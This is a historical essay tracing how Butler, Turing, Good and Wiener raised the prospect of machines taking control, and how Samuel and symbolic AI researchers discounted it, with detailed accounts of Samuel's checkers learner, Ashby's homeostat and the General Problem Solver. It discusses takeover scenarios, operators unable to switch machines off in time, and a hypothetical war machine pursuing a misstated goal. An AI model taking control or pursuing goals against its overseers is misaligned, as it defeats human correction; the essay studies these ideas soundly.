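# Why early AI pioneers and critics discounted machine takeover, 1950s to 1990s

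## The warnings of Butler, Turing and Good, and the field that heard them

Machine takeover is the prospect that intelligent machines will come to control human affairs without human consent. Novelists and playwrights used the idea long before anyone built an electronic computer. Between 1950 and 1965, three mathematicians presented it as a real possibility: Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who had broken German ciphers together during the Second World War, and Norbert Wiener of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Over the next four decades, most of the people who built artificial intelligence (AI) and most of its critics set the warning aside for many different reasons, some of them good.

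Human-level AI means a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Cybernetics is Wiener's 1948 name for the study of control, communication and feedback in animals and machines. Its standard example is a device like the thermostat, which compares a room's temperature with the setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. Cyberneticians hoped to explain purposeful behaviour in living things the same way. In symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field from the late 1950s to the 1980s, the programmer represents facts as explicit symbols and writes rules that the machine uses to draw conclusions from them.

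The computers of the period were weak. Cambridge University's EDSAC, which began work in 1949, carried out some 650 instructions a second, and the fastest machine of 1964, the CDC 6600, about three million. Governments and firms used them for ballistics, weapons physics, statistics and payrolls. By 1965 researchers had also written programs that proved theorems in elementary logic and played draughts respectably and chess badly. No program could hold an open conversation or switch to a task other than the one its programmer had chosen. Good himself acknowledged in 1965 that machines were faster and more accurate at routine calculation, while people had more imagination. Nobody knew how to build the kind of machine the warnings concerned, so for a long time both sides had to rely on argument alone.

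### Butler's letter of 1863

The oldest of these warnings, Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, is at least half a joke. Butler was an Englishman who spent four years in New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin* recounts that he obtained *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived and began to wrestle with Darwin's theory in a Christchurch newspaper, *The Press*. The paper printed the letter, which he signed "Cellarius", on 13 June 1863.

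Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from earlier forms. He compared natural selection to the way people keep and improve the machines that serve them. People were also giving machines more and more "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he thought would one day be to machines what intellect has been to humanity. "In the course of ages we shall find ourselves the inferior race", he wrote. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because they would still need people to feed, repair and reproduce them. People would be well fed and perhaps happier than before. He then called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if anybody thought this impossible, human servitude had already begun.

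Butler's comic letter gives the machines perpetually calm minds, free of ambition and wants. Human beings bring about their own demotion by making one useful improvement after another, until they cannot do without the machines. Butler reworked the letter as "The Book of the Machines" in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872). Turing read the novel in his late teens, and his mother thought it might have set him thinking about building an intelligent machine.

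### Turing's two broadcasts

Turing made his remarks on takeover in two BBC radio talks of 1951. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, broadcast on 15 May, he said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled". He compared this with the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede humanity, which hardly anybody disputes in theory and nobody worries about. He called the danger from machines "remote but not astronomically remote", and said that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next millennium.

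*Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk Turing gave on the discussion programme *The '51 Society*, went further. Turing asked his audience to assume that intelligent machines were possible and to consider the consequences. Once machine thinking had started, he said, it would probably not take long "to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. He concluded that "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", and referred his listeners to *Erewhon* for an illustration.

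In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, Turing had already explained why he expected machine intelligence to develop quickly. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it. The experimenter would vary its structure, keep the changes that worked and discard the rest, as evolution does with mutations, except that an intelligent experimenter can choose which changes to try. Such a machine would acquire abilities that its maker had not written into it, whereas most of Turing's contemporaries pictured a computer as a very fast clerk following orders.

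### Was Turing joking?

Scholars disagree about how seriously to take these talks. Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher who has written widely on Turing, holds that he was making fun of panic about machines. In 2015 she called his response "gentle mockery", though with "a serious edge" (quoted in Gonçalves 2023, *Irony with a Point*). Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, dismissed the same passages in 2004 as "comic-strip stuff". *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (Oxford University Press, 2018) describes British newspapers of the late 1940s telling readers that "the controlled monster" might become "the monster in control", and presents Turing as a voice of sanity who satirised both dystopians and utopians. The reading of the talks as mockery rests on Turing's references to the pig and the rat, his talk of the species being humbled, and his use of a comic novel as an authority.

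By contrast, Wilks's *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (2019) quotes Turing as giving a straightforward warning. But the quotation omits the pig and the rat, skipping from the humbling of the species to "this new danger", which makes Turing sound graver than he did on the air. The Oxford article has the opposite fault. It stops at the pig and the rat and leaves out Turing's explanation that people ignore the threat from those animals because they have lived beside them for ages without seeing them grow much cleverer, whereas the threat from machines "is much closer". It also treats the reference to *Erewhon* as the sign that the line about the pig is ironic, although Turing made that reference in the other talk. With the missing sentences restored, the comparison is a joke at the expense of listeners who think their own position permanent, but the forecast still stands.

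Gonçalves interprets the irony in light of the disputes that led up to 1951. Hartree had written to *The Times* in November 1946 that computing machines "can only do precisely what they are instructed to do". Charles Darwin, grandson of the naturalist and director of the laboratory where Turing was then designing a computer, publicly backed Hartree. Turing replied in a lecture in February 1947. He said Hartree's description was true of how people had used machines so far, but asked why they should always use them that way. He also predicted that experts whose work a machine could take over would protect themselves with "well chosen gibberish". Hartree renewed the attack in a 1949 book, now citing Ada Lovelace, who had written about Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine in 1843. According to *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024), Hartree was apparently the first computer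 pioneer of the century to acknowledge her work. Turing named the resulting argument "Lady Lovelace's objection", the claim that a computer originates nothing and does only what we know how to order it to do. He again answered that machines could learn.

That same summer the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi became new opponents of Turing in Manchester, where he now worked. In a lecture on 9 June 1949, Jefferson argued against thinking machines, partly on political grounds. He warned that thinking of minds as machines "lends itself to certain political dogmas inimical to man's happiness". He also argued that no machine would write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. *The Times* asked Turing for a reply, and he said he did not think one could draw the line even at sonnets, though a machine's sonnet would be "better appreciated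 by another machine". A Benedictine monk, Dom Illtyd Trethowan, wrote in to urge "responsible scientists" to dissociate themselves from the work. The *British Medical Journal* was calmer, and supposed that "Probably he did not mean this to be taken too seriously". The habit of discounting Turing's forecasts because he made them with humor therefore began as soon as he made them.

Gonçalves argues that Turing aimed the humiliation he promised at intellectuals in authority more than at the human race, and that Turing half hoped for it, since clever machines that ordinary people owned and educated would spread power more evenly. Gonçalves's *Machines will think* (2020) had already interpreted the whole of Turing's test for machine intelligence as part of the controversy with Hartree, Polanyi and Jefferson. There is strong evidence that Turing's jokes carried a serious argument, because he made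 much the same one every year from 1947 to 1951, in lectures, a technical report, a philosophy journal and on the radio. The evidence for his social hope is weaker, because Gonçalves has to assemble it from asides and concedes that Turing preferred to raise such matters in passing.

Turing also had a theory of why people would not listen. His 1950 paper describes a "'Heads in the Sand' Objection", which holds that "the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful", so we should hope that they cannot. He thought this feeling was strongest among intellectuals, because they value the power of thinking most and tend to base their belief in human superiority on it. The remark is shrewd about motives, but a person can dislike a conclusion and still have sound reasons for rejecting it.

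Turing did not sound alarmed in the talks. He expected machines to take control, but apart from a passing mention of the power switch he suggested nothing that anyone should do about it, so it is slightly generous to call the talks warnings.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The idea that machines might design their successors was circulating by the late 1940s. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Luke Muehlhauser's timeline of early arguments about the risk, quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who argued in 1948 and 1949 that automata below a certain level of complexity can build only automata simpler than themselves. Automata above that level could produce others "more complex and of higher potentialities than itself", and the process could become explosive. In 1959 Good applied the idea to intelligence. He wrote that once people had a machine good enough to design a better one, an "explosion"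 would clearly occur, and it might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

The version everyone cites is Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which appeared in 1965 in the yearbook *Advances in Computers*. The argument takes up a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
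2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

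Good's argument is weakest between its third step and its fourth. Even if a machine can design a better one, the improvement may be small, and each further gain may be harder to find, so progress could level off well short of an explosion. Good's definition also compares the machine with any single person, but engineers design computers in large teams, so a machine might surpass every individual designer and still not outpace an industry. These points do not refute Good, but they show that his argument needs a further premise about how much improvement further design effort yields. He called the explosion unquestionable without supplying that premise.

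The condition at the end matters more for the question of takeover. In 1959 Good had put the burden on the builders: "The important thing will be to give them the aim of serving human beings". In 1965 he hoped that the machine would explain to people how to control it, which helps only if it is already inclined to be helpful and truthful. The builders therefore need some control over it before they can safely take its advice. Good found it curious that people so seldom made his point outside science fiction.

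Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. His monograph opens with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", and most of it concerns how to build one, with long sections on how networks of nerve-like cells might store meaning. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would succeed before the end of the century. A reader in 1965 could have taken the paper as an enthusiast's proposal and easily overlooked its caveat.

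The manner of all three warnings therefore made them easy to discount. Butler was a satirist, Turing was teasing in his broadcast, and Good wanted the machine built as soon as possible. Wiener's 1960 article was more sober, and it drew a direct rebuttal. The warnings also had to overcome prejudice against the idea of a thinking machine. Good (1962) recalled in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* that when Turing wrote his paper, most scientists had rejected the idea by "primitive scientific induction": no machine had ever thought, so none would. In 1948, Turing had similarly attributed the belief that machinery could do only simple, repetitive jobs to the limited machinery people had known until about 1940.

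Over the following decades, people gave reasons beyond that prejudice for discounting the warnings. Arthur Samuel of IBM answered Wiener that a machine has no will of its own. The founders of symbolic AI moved away from cybernetics and its interest in purpose. Others held that machines would lack human motives, or that engineers could build in safety, as Isaac Asimov's fictional robots suggested. Many came to associate the fear with newspapers and films. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that human-level AI was out of reach, and researchers who disagreed with him often thought it was distant enough that the problem could wait. Failed forecasts and lost funding then made large claims about AI look foolish, while Joseph Weizenbaum and other critics thought the real danger was the people who used computers.

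## Samuel's reply to Wiener that a machine has no will of its own

Wiener's warning, unlike Turing's or Good's, drew a prompt public answer from somebody who built learning machines. Wiener first gave it as a lecture in Chicago on 27 December 1959, and *Science* printed it on 6 May 1960. Arthur Samuel's refutation appeared there on 16 September. Samuel was an engineer at IBM, which had a commercial interest in calming fears about computers, but he also knew the subject at first hand, since his own checkers (draughts) program was Wiener's main example of a machine that had outplayed its maker.

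### Wiener's argument

Wiener (1960) began *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* with a belief that he wanted his readers to give up, that because "nothing can come out of the machine which has not been put into it", a machine must always stay under its maker's control and somebody can step in at any time to change what it does. He complained that people had "pooh-poohed" the danger on this basis and flatly contradicted Butler.

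Wiener thought the inference failed for machines that learn. A simple game-playing program gives fixed numerical weights to features such as the number of pieces, and picks the legal move with the highest total. A better program reviews finished games, works out which weights would have fitted the wins better than the losses, and uses them in later games. Its opponents' old tricks then stop working. Wiener reported that after ten to twenty hours of practice such programs could clearly outplay their programmers at checkers, and concluded that they escaped "the completely effective control" of the people who made them.

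Speed makes this worse. Wiener allowed that people might in principle come to understand anything a machine does, but they may not manage it in time, just as a driver may hit a wall before he can react. The operator of a fast machine may have a working switch and still not know, "until too late, when to turn it off". Wiener compared him to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand up because his limbs send him no information about their position. Turing had mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep machines subservient, and the main difficulty with relying on this is that the operator may not know in time that he should do it.

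An incomplete instruction can then do great damage before anyone corrects it. In Wiener's example, the owner of a bottle factory who programs it for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also retold W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in factory machinery.

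In his gravest example, Wiener thought it quite possible that governments would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Programmers would have to train the machines on war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules at the cost of national survival. Wiener concluded that people who use a machine too fast for them to interrupt should make sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

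Wiener also drew an analogy with slavery. A master wants his slave to be intelligent, so that the slave can help him, and also subservient, but Wiener wrote that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". He supposed that clever Greek slaves had often ended up directing duller Roman masters. As machines grew more capable, he thought, the machine dominance that Butler had foreseen came nearer.

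The slavery argument is the weakest of these. A Greek slave had wants of his own before anyone enslaved him, and his intelligence only gave him the means to pursue them. Wiener did not explain where a machine would get such wants. The bottle factory is a mild case because the owner can walk into his warehouse and look. The danger is serious only when the purpose is badly stated and people cannot correct the process in time, as with the war machine. That machine would not need to rebel. As the historian Hong (2004) summarises the case in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, it would do its damage simply by following the programmed rules.

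### Samuel's refutation

Samuel took Wiener to be attributing something like a will to machines. The core of his reply, which Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces, begins "A machine is not a genie". It does not work by magic, he went on, it has no will, and apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in". He was deliberately reaffirming, in almost the same words, the belief that Wiener had asked readers to reject. His argument runs as follows:

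1. The intentions that a machine seems to show are either the programmer's own, which he specified in advance, or "subsidiary intentions" that the machine derives from them.
2. The machine derives the subsidiary intentions by rules that the programmer also specified.
3. A program may one day revise its subsidiary intentions, revise the rules that produce them, or even design a better machine, but it can do none of this until somebody has instructed it how to proceed.
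4. However long the chain grows, it therefore remains a way of carrying out human wishes, and at no point does the machine acquire a will of its own.
5. Anyone who thinks otherwise must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

Samuel's reply is the classic statement of the tool view, the claim that a machine only carries out its programmer's intentions, so any danger comes from the people who make or use it. This view fits engineers' daily experience. When a program does something strange, they look for the instruction responsible and eventually find it, without having to suppose that the machine wanted anything. Samuel did not deny that machines exceed their designers in particular abilities, as a car outruns the engineer who designed it. The third step of his argument also covers the self-improving machine that Good had described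 in 1959. Samuel argued that a machine that designs its successor is still carrying out instructions.

Samuel allowed one possible exception, the networks of randomly connected artificial nerve cells that some researchers hoped to train by reward and punishment. Nobody would know the connections inside such a network, so nobody could predict its behaviour exactly, and it might be dangerous. But the largest networks that anyone could then build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain, and Samuel did not think they were a threat. He said that people would have to look at the question much more closely if such machines became practical. Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, still described the whole field as "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Such networks did become practical, and trained networks of artificial nerve cells are now the basis of the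 leading AI systems.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's answer

Samuel's claim goes back to Lovelace's 1843 notes on Babbage's Analytical Engine. She wrote that the engine had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers strengthened this into the Lovelace objection by adding the word "only". Turing noted in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that her sentence does not contain the word. Lovelace was also describing one particular design. Hartree, who had revived her remark, added that it did not rule out future equipment that would "think for itself" or learn, and Turing thoroughly agreed.

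Turing's first reply to the stronger version of the objection was rather weak. He said that machines often took him by surprise, but admitted that this was largely because he did his calculations carelessly. He expected his critic to credit the surprise to some creative act of Turing's own, not to the machine. His explanation of the mistake behind the objection is better. He wrote that people assume a mind that has a fact also has all its consequences at once. Nobody does, so a person can write down instructions without knowing what they will lead to. Turing had put a small program on the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another within two seconds, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its answers to predict the next one.

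Turing thought the objection applied least to learning machines. Someone doing an ordinary calculation on a computer tries to keep a clear picture of its state at every moment, but the teacher of a learning machine will often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", though he may still be able to predict its behaviour to some extent. By 1950 Turing had taught only one simple machine a few things, by methods so unorthodox that he did not count the experiment a real success. Samuel's program, nine years later, was a much better example of a learning machine.

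### How the checkers program learned

The program that Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, described could not play out every line to the end of the game, because checkers has far too many possible positions. It looked a few moves ahead and scored the positions it reached. It then chose its move on the assumption that it would always pick the best continuation for itself and its opponent the worst for it. The score came from a "scoring polynomial", in this case a weighted sum:

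score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Samuel gave the program a list of features that he thought might matter, without knowing how much each one mattered or even whether it helped or hurt the player. Each feature was something the program could measure on the board, such as which side had more freedom to move or held more of the centre.

To find out how much weight each feature deserved, the program compared the score that its polynomial gave a position immediately with the score that it obtained by looking ahead. The second score is usually more reliable, because looking ahead reveals captures and traps. If the second score was higher, the first had been too low, so the features that had pushed it up deserved more weight and those that had pulled it down deserved less.

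To illustrate one update with invented numbers, suppose that both sides have equal pieces and that mobility and control of the centre each have a weight of 4. The program is 3 ahead in mobility and 2 behind in the centre, so the polynomial gives 4 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 4. Looking ahead gives 9, so the immediate score was too low. The mobility term had correctly raised the score, while the centre term had wrongly lowered it.

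For each feature, the program kept a running mark between −1 and +1 that recorded how consistently the feature had pushed in the right direction. If both marks stand at 0.50 and each new comparison counts for a sixteenth, mobility's mark moves a sixteenth of the way towards +1, to about 0.53, and the centre's moves a sixteenth of the way towards −1, to about 0.41. The program then resets the weights in proportion to the marks. With mobility still at 4, the centre's weight falls to about 3.1, and the same position now scores 12 − 6.1, or about 5.9, which is closer to 9. (The real program also rounded its weights, which the example ignores.) If a feature's mark fell below zero, its weight became negative, and the program then treated the feature as a liability, even though Samuel might have listed it as an asset.

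One copy of the program adjusted its weights in this way while playing another copy whose weights stayed fixed during the game. When the learning copy won, the other copied its weights. Samuel also had to supply what he called "a sense of direction". A program that only tries to make its two estimates agree could do so with weights that have nothing to do with winning, so he set the value of being ahead in pieces himself and did not let the program change it.

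After eight or ten hours of play, Samuel's checkers program could learn to play better than he did. By Wiener's later account, it beat Samuel fairly consistently for a considerable period, but Samuel was no expert, and with a little more instruction and practice he could beat it again. In a follow-up paper, *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II*, Samuel reported much stronger play but acknowledged that the program still could not outplay checker masters.

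### What Samuel had put in

Samuel gave the program the rules of checkers, the method of looking ahead, the list of features, the fixed value of pieces, and the procedure for changing the weights. He did not specify the weights or, for many features, whether they helped or harmed the player. The program could replace a feature in its polynomial with another from his list, but it could not create new ones.

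Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in is therefore true in one sense and false in another. The final weights followed from his instructions and the games played, much as a theorem follows from axioms, so in that sense he had put them in. But he did not know what they would be, and if he had, he would not have needed the learning procedure. The sense in which the claim is true is not reassuring, because people control a machine using what they know about it, and they do not know everything their instructions imply. Turing had made essentially this point ten years earlier.

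Samuel's argument about intentions is stronger. Every weight the program learned served the goal he had chosen for it, playing better checkers, and the program never developed another goal. Wiener stretched the word "control" when he said that such programs escaped their makers' effective control. Samuel had lost only the ability to beat his program, and he could still stop the machine, read its weights or change its list of features whenever he liked.

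The rules of checkers settle who has won, so a program that plays to win does exactly what its author wanted. The makers of a war machine have to find a formula for national victory, and they may choose a bad one. Suppose the machine works out that sacrificing its own side's cities earns the most points. On Samuel's account this is a subsidiary intention, derived by the programmer's rules from the programmer's goal, so it ultimately belongs to the programmer, even though the programmer never wanted it. Samuel was using "intention" for what the programmer had written, whereas people normally use it for what somebody meant, and Wiener was warning about the difference between the two. Samuel's reply rules out a machine that rebels but not one that obeys a badly written order, and checkers could not test that second case because its aim cannot be misstated.

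Samuel's "subsidiary intentions" are much the same as what are now called instrumental subgoals, aims that a system adopts only because they help it reach the goal it was given. Samuel found it reassuring that a machine's subsidiary intentions derive from the goal it was given. Whether this is reassuring depends on which subgoals a capable machine would derive, and later experiments with trained systems provide more direct evidence on that than anything Samuel or Wiener could observe.

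Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory human will omits a third option. Many philosophers hold that people have real wills even though their brains work by ordinary physical causes, and someone who agrees can say that a sufficiently complex machine might also have a will. Samuel's test of origins, which assigns intentions to whoever supplied the starting point and the rules, would also assign a child's intentions to her parents. Her first wants come from her genes and many of the rest from her upbringing, and she did not choose the process by which she forms new ones. Samuel could answer that parents do not write out a child's rules step by step, as a programmer does. That difference is real, but it shrinks as programmers leave more of a machine's behaviour to learning.

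Wiener had partly invited Samuel's reply about magic by using magical tales. The broom in "The Sorcerer's Apprentice" and the monkey's paw do literally what people ask, without malice, while the genie whom the fisherman frees in the *Arabian Nights* has sworn to kill his rescuer. "A machine is not a genie" is a fair answer to the genie story, but it doesn't answer the story of the broom.

### Wiener's last book and Samuel's last word

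Wiener returned to the checkers program in *God and Golem, Inc.*, a short book on cybernetics and religion that he finished in August 1963. He cited Samuel's 1959 paper but never mentioned Samuel's refutation. He did address its central claim, writing that "It may be said" that the designer had built all the machine's unexpected intelligence into it. He agreed that this was true in one sense, but replied that the designer need not have foreseen all of the machine's new habits. If Samuel had foreseen them, Wiener argued, he could easily have beaten his own program, and for a time he could not.

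This answers "nothing comes out which has not been put in" but not the question of will. Wiener also said nothing about the alternative of magic or illusion. His argument about purposes did not require a machine to have a will, and he restated it without one. "A goal-seeking mechanism will not necessarily seek our goals", he wrote, unless its designers make it do so, and to do that they must foresee every step. People usually get what they want by checking their progress and correcting course, which they cannot do with a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. Wiener said he would hate to ride in the first car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle that let him take over before it hit a tree.

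Wiener had already denied that machines had wills eight years before Samuel did. In a 1952 paper, "The Future of Automatic Machinery", he wrote that the dangers of the machine were "not those of an independent will" but came from its being "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings". Steven Pinker, in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, quotes a similar remark by Wiener, that the danger comes "from what man makes of it". When U.S. News & World Report asked him in *Machines Smarter Than Men?* whether computers might get the upper hand, Wiener said there was definitely that danger, and that it was "essentially intellectual laziness".

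Wiener was not perfectly consistent. According to the journalist John Markoff, the *New York Times* invited him in 1949 to summarise his views on the coming machine age, but the essay went unpublished at the time. In it he argued that giving a learning machine more independence also gives it more scope to defy its makers' wishes. That sounds closer to the genie than to the broom, and it predates his calm paper of 1952. Throughout these years he thought people would bring the danger on themselves by building machines they did not understand and giving them purposes they had not thought through. He was less settled on whether to describe the resulting machine as disobedient or too obedient.

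The mathematician P. R. Masani, who was editing Wiener's collected works, later asked Samuel to comment on the 1952 paper. In a draft of March 1981, Samuel (1981) called it "a level-headed assessment" and approved of the line about human stupidities. He contrasted it with the 1960 article, in which he thought Wiener had shown an "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He said Wiener's fears had proved "largely unjustified" and computers had done a great deal of good. In another version of the comments, he accused people who shared Wiener's view of "flaying the computer for man's failings".

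The twenty good years Samuel pointed to are weak evidence, because nobody in that time had built a machine with anything like the abilities that worried Wiener. Samuel's own reading of the 1952 paper also creates a problem for his argument. He attributed Wiener's early calm to a belief that computers would always be far simpler than brains and so severely limited in what they could do. He then reported that this gap had narrowed greatly, that new chips might soon hold a million circuit elements, and that computers were taking over work once reserved for people. Yet he maintained that Wiener's conclusion was "still valid", without replacing the premise he had just weakened. He conceded that these developments would have greatly increased Wiener's alarm. In his covering letter he told Masani that he had found it "very difficult to differ with Professor Wiener as much as I do" and still write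 a satisfactory review.

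## How symbolic AI displaced cybernetics and its study of purpose

Wiener's theory of purpose did not require a mind, so he could warn about a machine's purposes without claiming that it had a will. The theory was central to research on intelligent machines in the 1940s and early 1950s, but symbolic AI then replaced it with programs whose users typed in the goal. If a goal is whatever the user enters, nobody needs to ask what the machine is actually aiming at, so this change of method may be one reason the warnings were neglected.

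### Purpose as behaviour steered by feedback

During the Second World War, Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but as Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as action that narrows the gap between the present state and an intended one. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow extended the idea to animals and people. They called active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation to another object or event.

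Rosenblueth and colleagues separated a machine's own purpose from that of the person who makes or uses it. A clockmaker has a purpose, but his clock does not work towards any final condition. A soldier can aim a gun, but he can also fire it at random, so reaching a target is not part of how the gun works. They called machines such as target-seeking torpedoes "intrinsically purposeful". Such a torpedo steers by negative feedback, using signals from its target to detect how far off course it is and reduce the error. If it corrects too strongly, it swings from side to side and misses. The researchers compared this with patients who have a damaged cerebellum, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water, until it spills.

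Scientists distrusted explanations by purpose because they seemed to put the cause of an event after the event. Feedback removes this difficulty because the torpedo's present error steers it at each moment. The phrase "may be interpreted" in the definition still leaves much to the observer's judgment, and the three men admitted that their definition was "relatively vague".

Their definition nevertheless matters for machine takeover, because it identifies a machine's purpose by what an observer sees it steer towards, which may not be what its designer intended. Suppose a torpedo steers towards the loudest engine in range. Its designer wants to sink enemy ships, but if the loudest engine belongs to the ship that fired it, the torpedo will turn round, even though it has no mind and is not rebelling. Rosenblueth and colleagues did not conclude in 1943 that a machine's purpose could differ from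 its designer's, but Wiener reached essentially that conclusion in 1960.

### Ashby's homeostat

W. Ross Ashby, a psychiatrist at a mental hospital near Gloucester, built the homeostat, the machine that best shows what cyberneticians meant by purpose. Its only purpose was to regain stability when disturbed. Ashby made it from military surplus parts, and his notebooks first mention it on 19 November 1946 (British Library, 2016).

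In *Design for a Brain*, Ashby (1952) explained how the machine worked. It has four units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. Each magnet's position controls an electric current that its unit sends to the other three, pushing their magnets one way or the other. The machine's settings fix the direction and strength of each push. With some settings, the magnets settle in the middle and return there when somebody moves them. With others, each movement makes the next one larger, and the magnets swing out to the side.

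If a magnet swings about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closes and a switch steps to a new group of settings, which Ashby had taken from a table of random numbers. The four switches have 25 positions each, which gives 390,625 combinations. The switches keep stepping until a combination holds the magnets near the centre.

Ashby tested this by reversing a connection so that a unit's corrections made its error worse. On one occasion the first new setting restored stability. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed and the fourth worked. He contrasted this with an automatic pilot, which keeps an aeroplane level if an engineer has connected it to the ailerons correctly. If the connection is reversed, it makes every roll worse "to the very end". A homeostat in its place would change its own settings until it levelled the plane.

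In another test Ashby joined two of the magnets with a glass fibre, a complication he had not considered when he built the machine. The homeostat became unstable and then reached settings that worked with the fibre in place. When he removed the fibre, the homeostat became unstable again because the new settings depended on it.

Ashby could also train the homeostat. He pushed the first magnet, and if the second did not move the opposite way, he forced the third to an extreme position, which made the switches step. After two of these "punishments," the second magnet moved as he wanted, and it continued to do so in the remaining tests. The homeostat's one fixed aim was to keep its magnets within limits, and Ashby got the response he wanted by making every other response interfere with that aim.

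Time's *The Thinking Machine* reported Ashby's view that ordinary calculating machines merely take orders, whereas his took action on its own. His machine did find its own way to its goal, but Ashby had set that goal by choosing the limits. He estimated that a builder would have to adjust at least a thousand settings correctly to make an ordinary system of a thousand variables stable, but would need to specify only about six things if the system could reset itself. The builder of a self-resetting system knows much less about how it will behave, so it matters more that the few things he specifies are right.

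The homeostat was also very limited. It could only restore its own balance, and it did so by trying settings at random, with each trial no more likely to succeed than the last. A larger machine might have to search for an impossibly long time unless many of its settings happened to be stable. Anyone who wanted a machine to prove a theorem had good reason to try another approach.

### Goals in the General Problem Solver

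Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw of the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology developed a theory of problem solving that took tasks as given and did not address who sets them or why. In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (1958), they wrote that such a theory should predict how a problem solver performs on "specified tasks" and explain the processes it uses.

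In *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer* (1959), Newell, Shaw and Simon described the General Problem Solver, or GPS. It works on any problem that a person can state as objects and operators, where an operator turns one object into another, as a saw turns logs into boards. Its main method is means-ends analysis, which they illustrated with a father who wants to take his son to nursery school. The difference between what he has and what he wants is distance, which a car reduces, but his car needs a battery. A repair shop has batteries but must be told that he needs one, so he telephones.

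GPS does the same with symbols. The user gives it the operators, a table showing which operators affect which kinds of difference, and a ranking of the differences by difficulty. In one of their examples, the user enters the formula "R and (if not P then Q)" and asks GPS to turn it into "(Q or P) and R":

1. GPS compares the two formulas and finds that R is on the left in one and on the right in the other. The table lists a rule for swapping sides, which gives "(if not P then Q) and R".
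2. It compares again and finds an "if … then" where the target has an "or". The first rule in the table that affects connectives does not fit an "if … then" formula. Making it fit would mean removing a difference no easier than the one GPS is already working on, so it drops the attempt.
3. The next rule turns "if A then B" into "not A or B". The two negations of P cancel, which leaves "(P or Q) and R".
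4. P and Q are still in the wrong order. GPS swaps them and finds that the result matches the target.

The full record of this small proof contains sixteen goals. The user supplied the first, and GPS set up the other fifteen as steps towards it. Samuel meant this kind of goal when he wrote of subsidiary intentions a year later. The flowchart by Newell and colleagues begins with a "Command to achieve goal".

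Like the torpedo, GPS measures a gap and acts to reduce it. But the gap is between two strings of symbols in the computer's memory, and the goal is one of those strings, so an observer cannot discover that GPS is aiming at something else, as he might with the torpedo. This does no harm in formal logic, where the formula contains everything the user wants. The father's goal, however, leaves out some of what he wants, such as arriving without stealing his neighbour's car. If a program had only the distance to reduce and the neighbour's car in its table, nothing in it would rule out taking the car.

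Cybernetics had not explained where goals come from either. Engineers chose the torpedo's target, and Ashby chose the homeostat's limits. But cyberneticians identified a machine's purpose by observing its behavior, while users of the General Problem Solver could find its purpose stated in the input.

GPS could prove theorems and, with new definitions, trigonometric identities, one of which took 33 goals. The homeostat could do nothing like this. But the word "general" was optimistic. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell spent much of his career trying to overcome the "limitations and inflexibilities" of GPS and related programs.

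### Dartmouth and the name "artificial intelligence"

In the early 1950s the study of thinking machines had several names, including cybernetics, automata theory and complex information processing, according to Wikiwand's *Dartmouth workshop*. John McCarthy, a mathematician at Dartmouth College, wanted a name that made the aim explicit. He had been editing a volume of papers with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who preferred the modest title *Automata Studies*. McCarthy found many of the submissions pedestrian. He chose the name "artificial intelligence" for the summer meeting he was planning.

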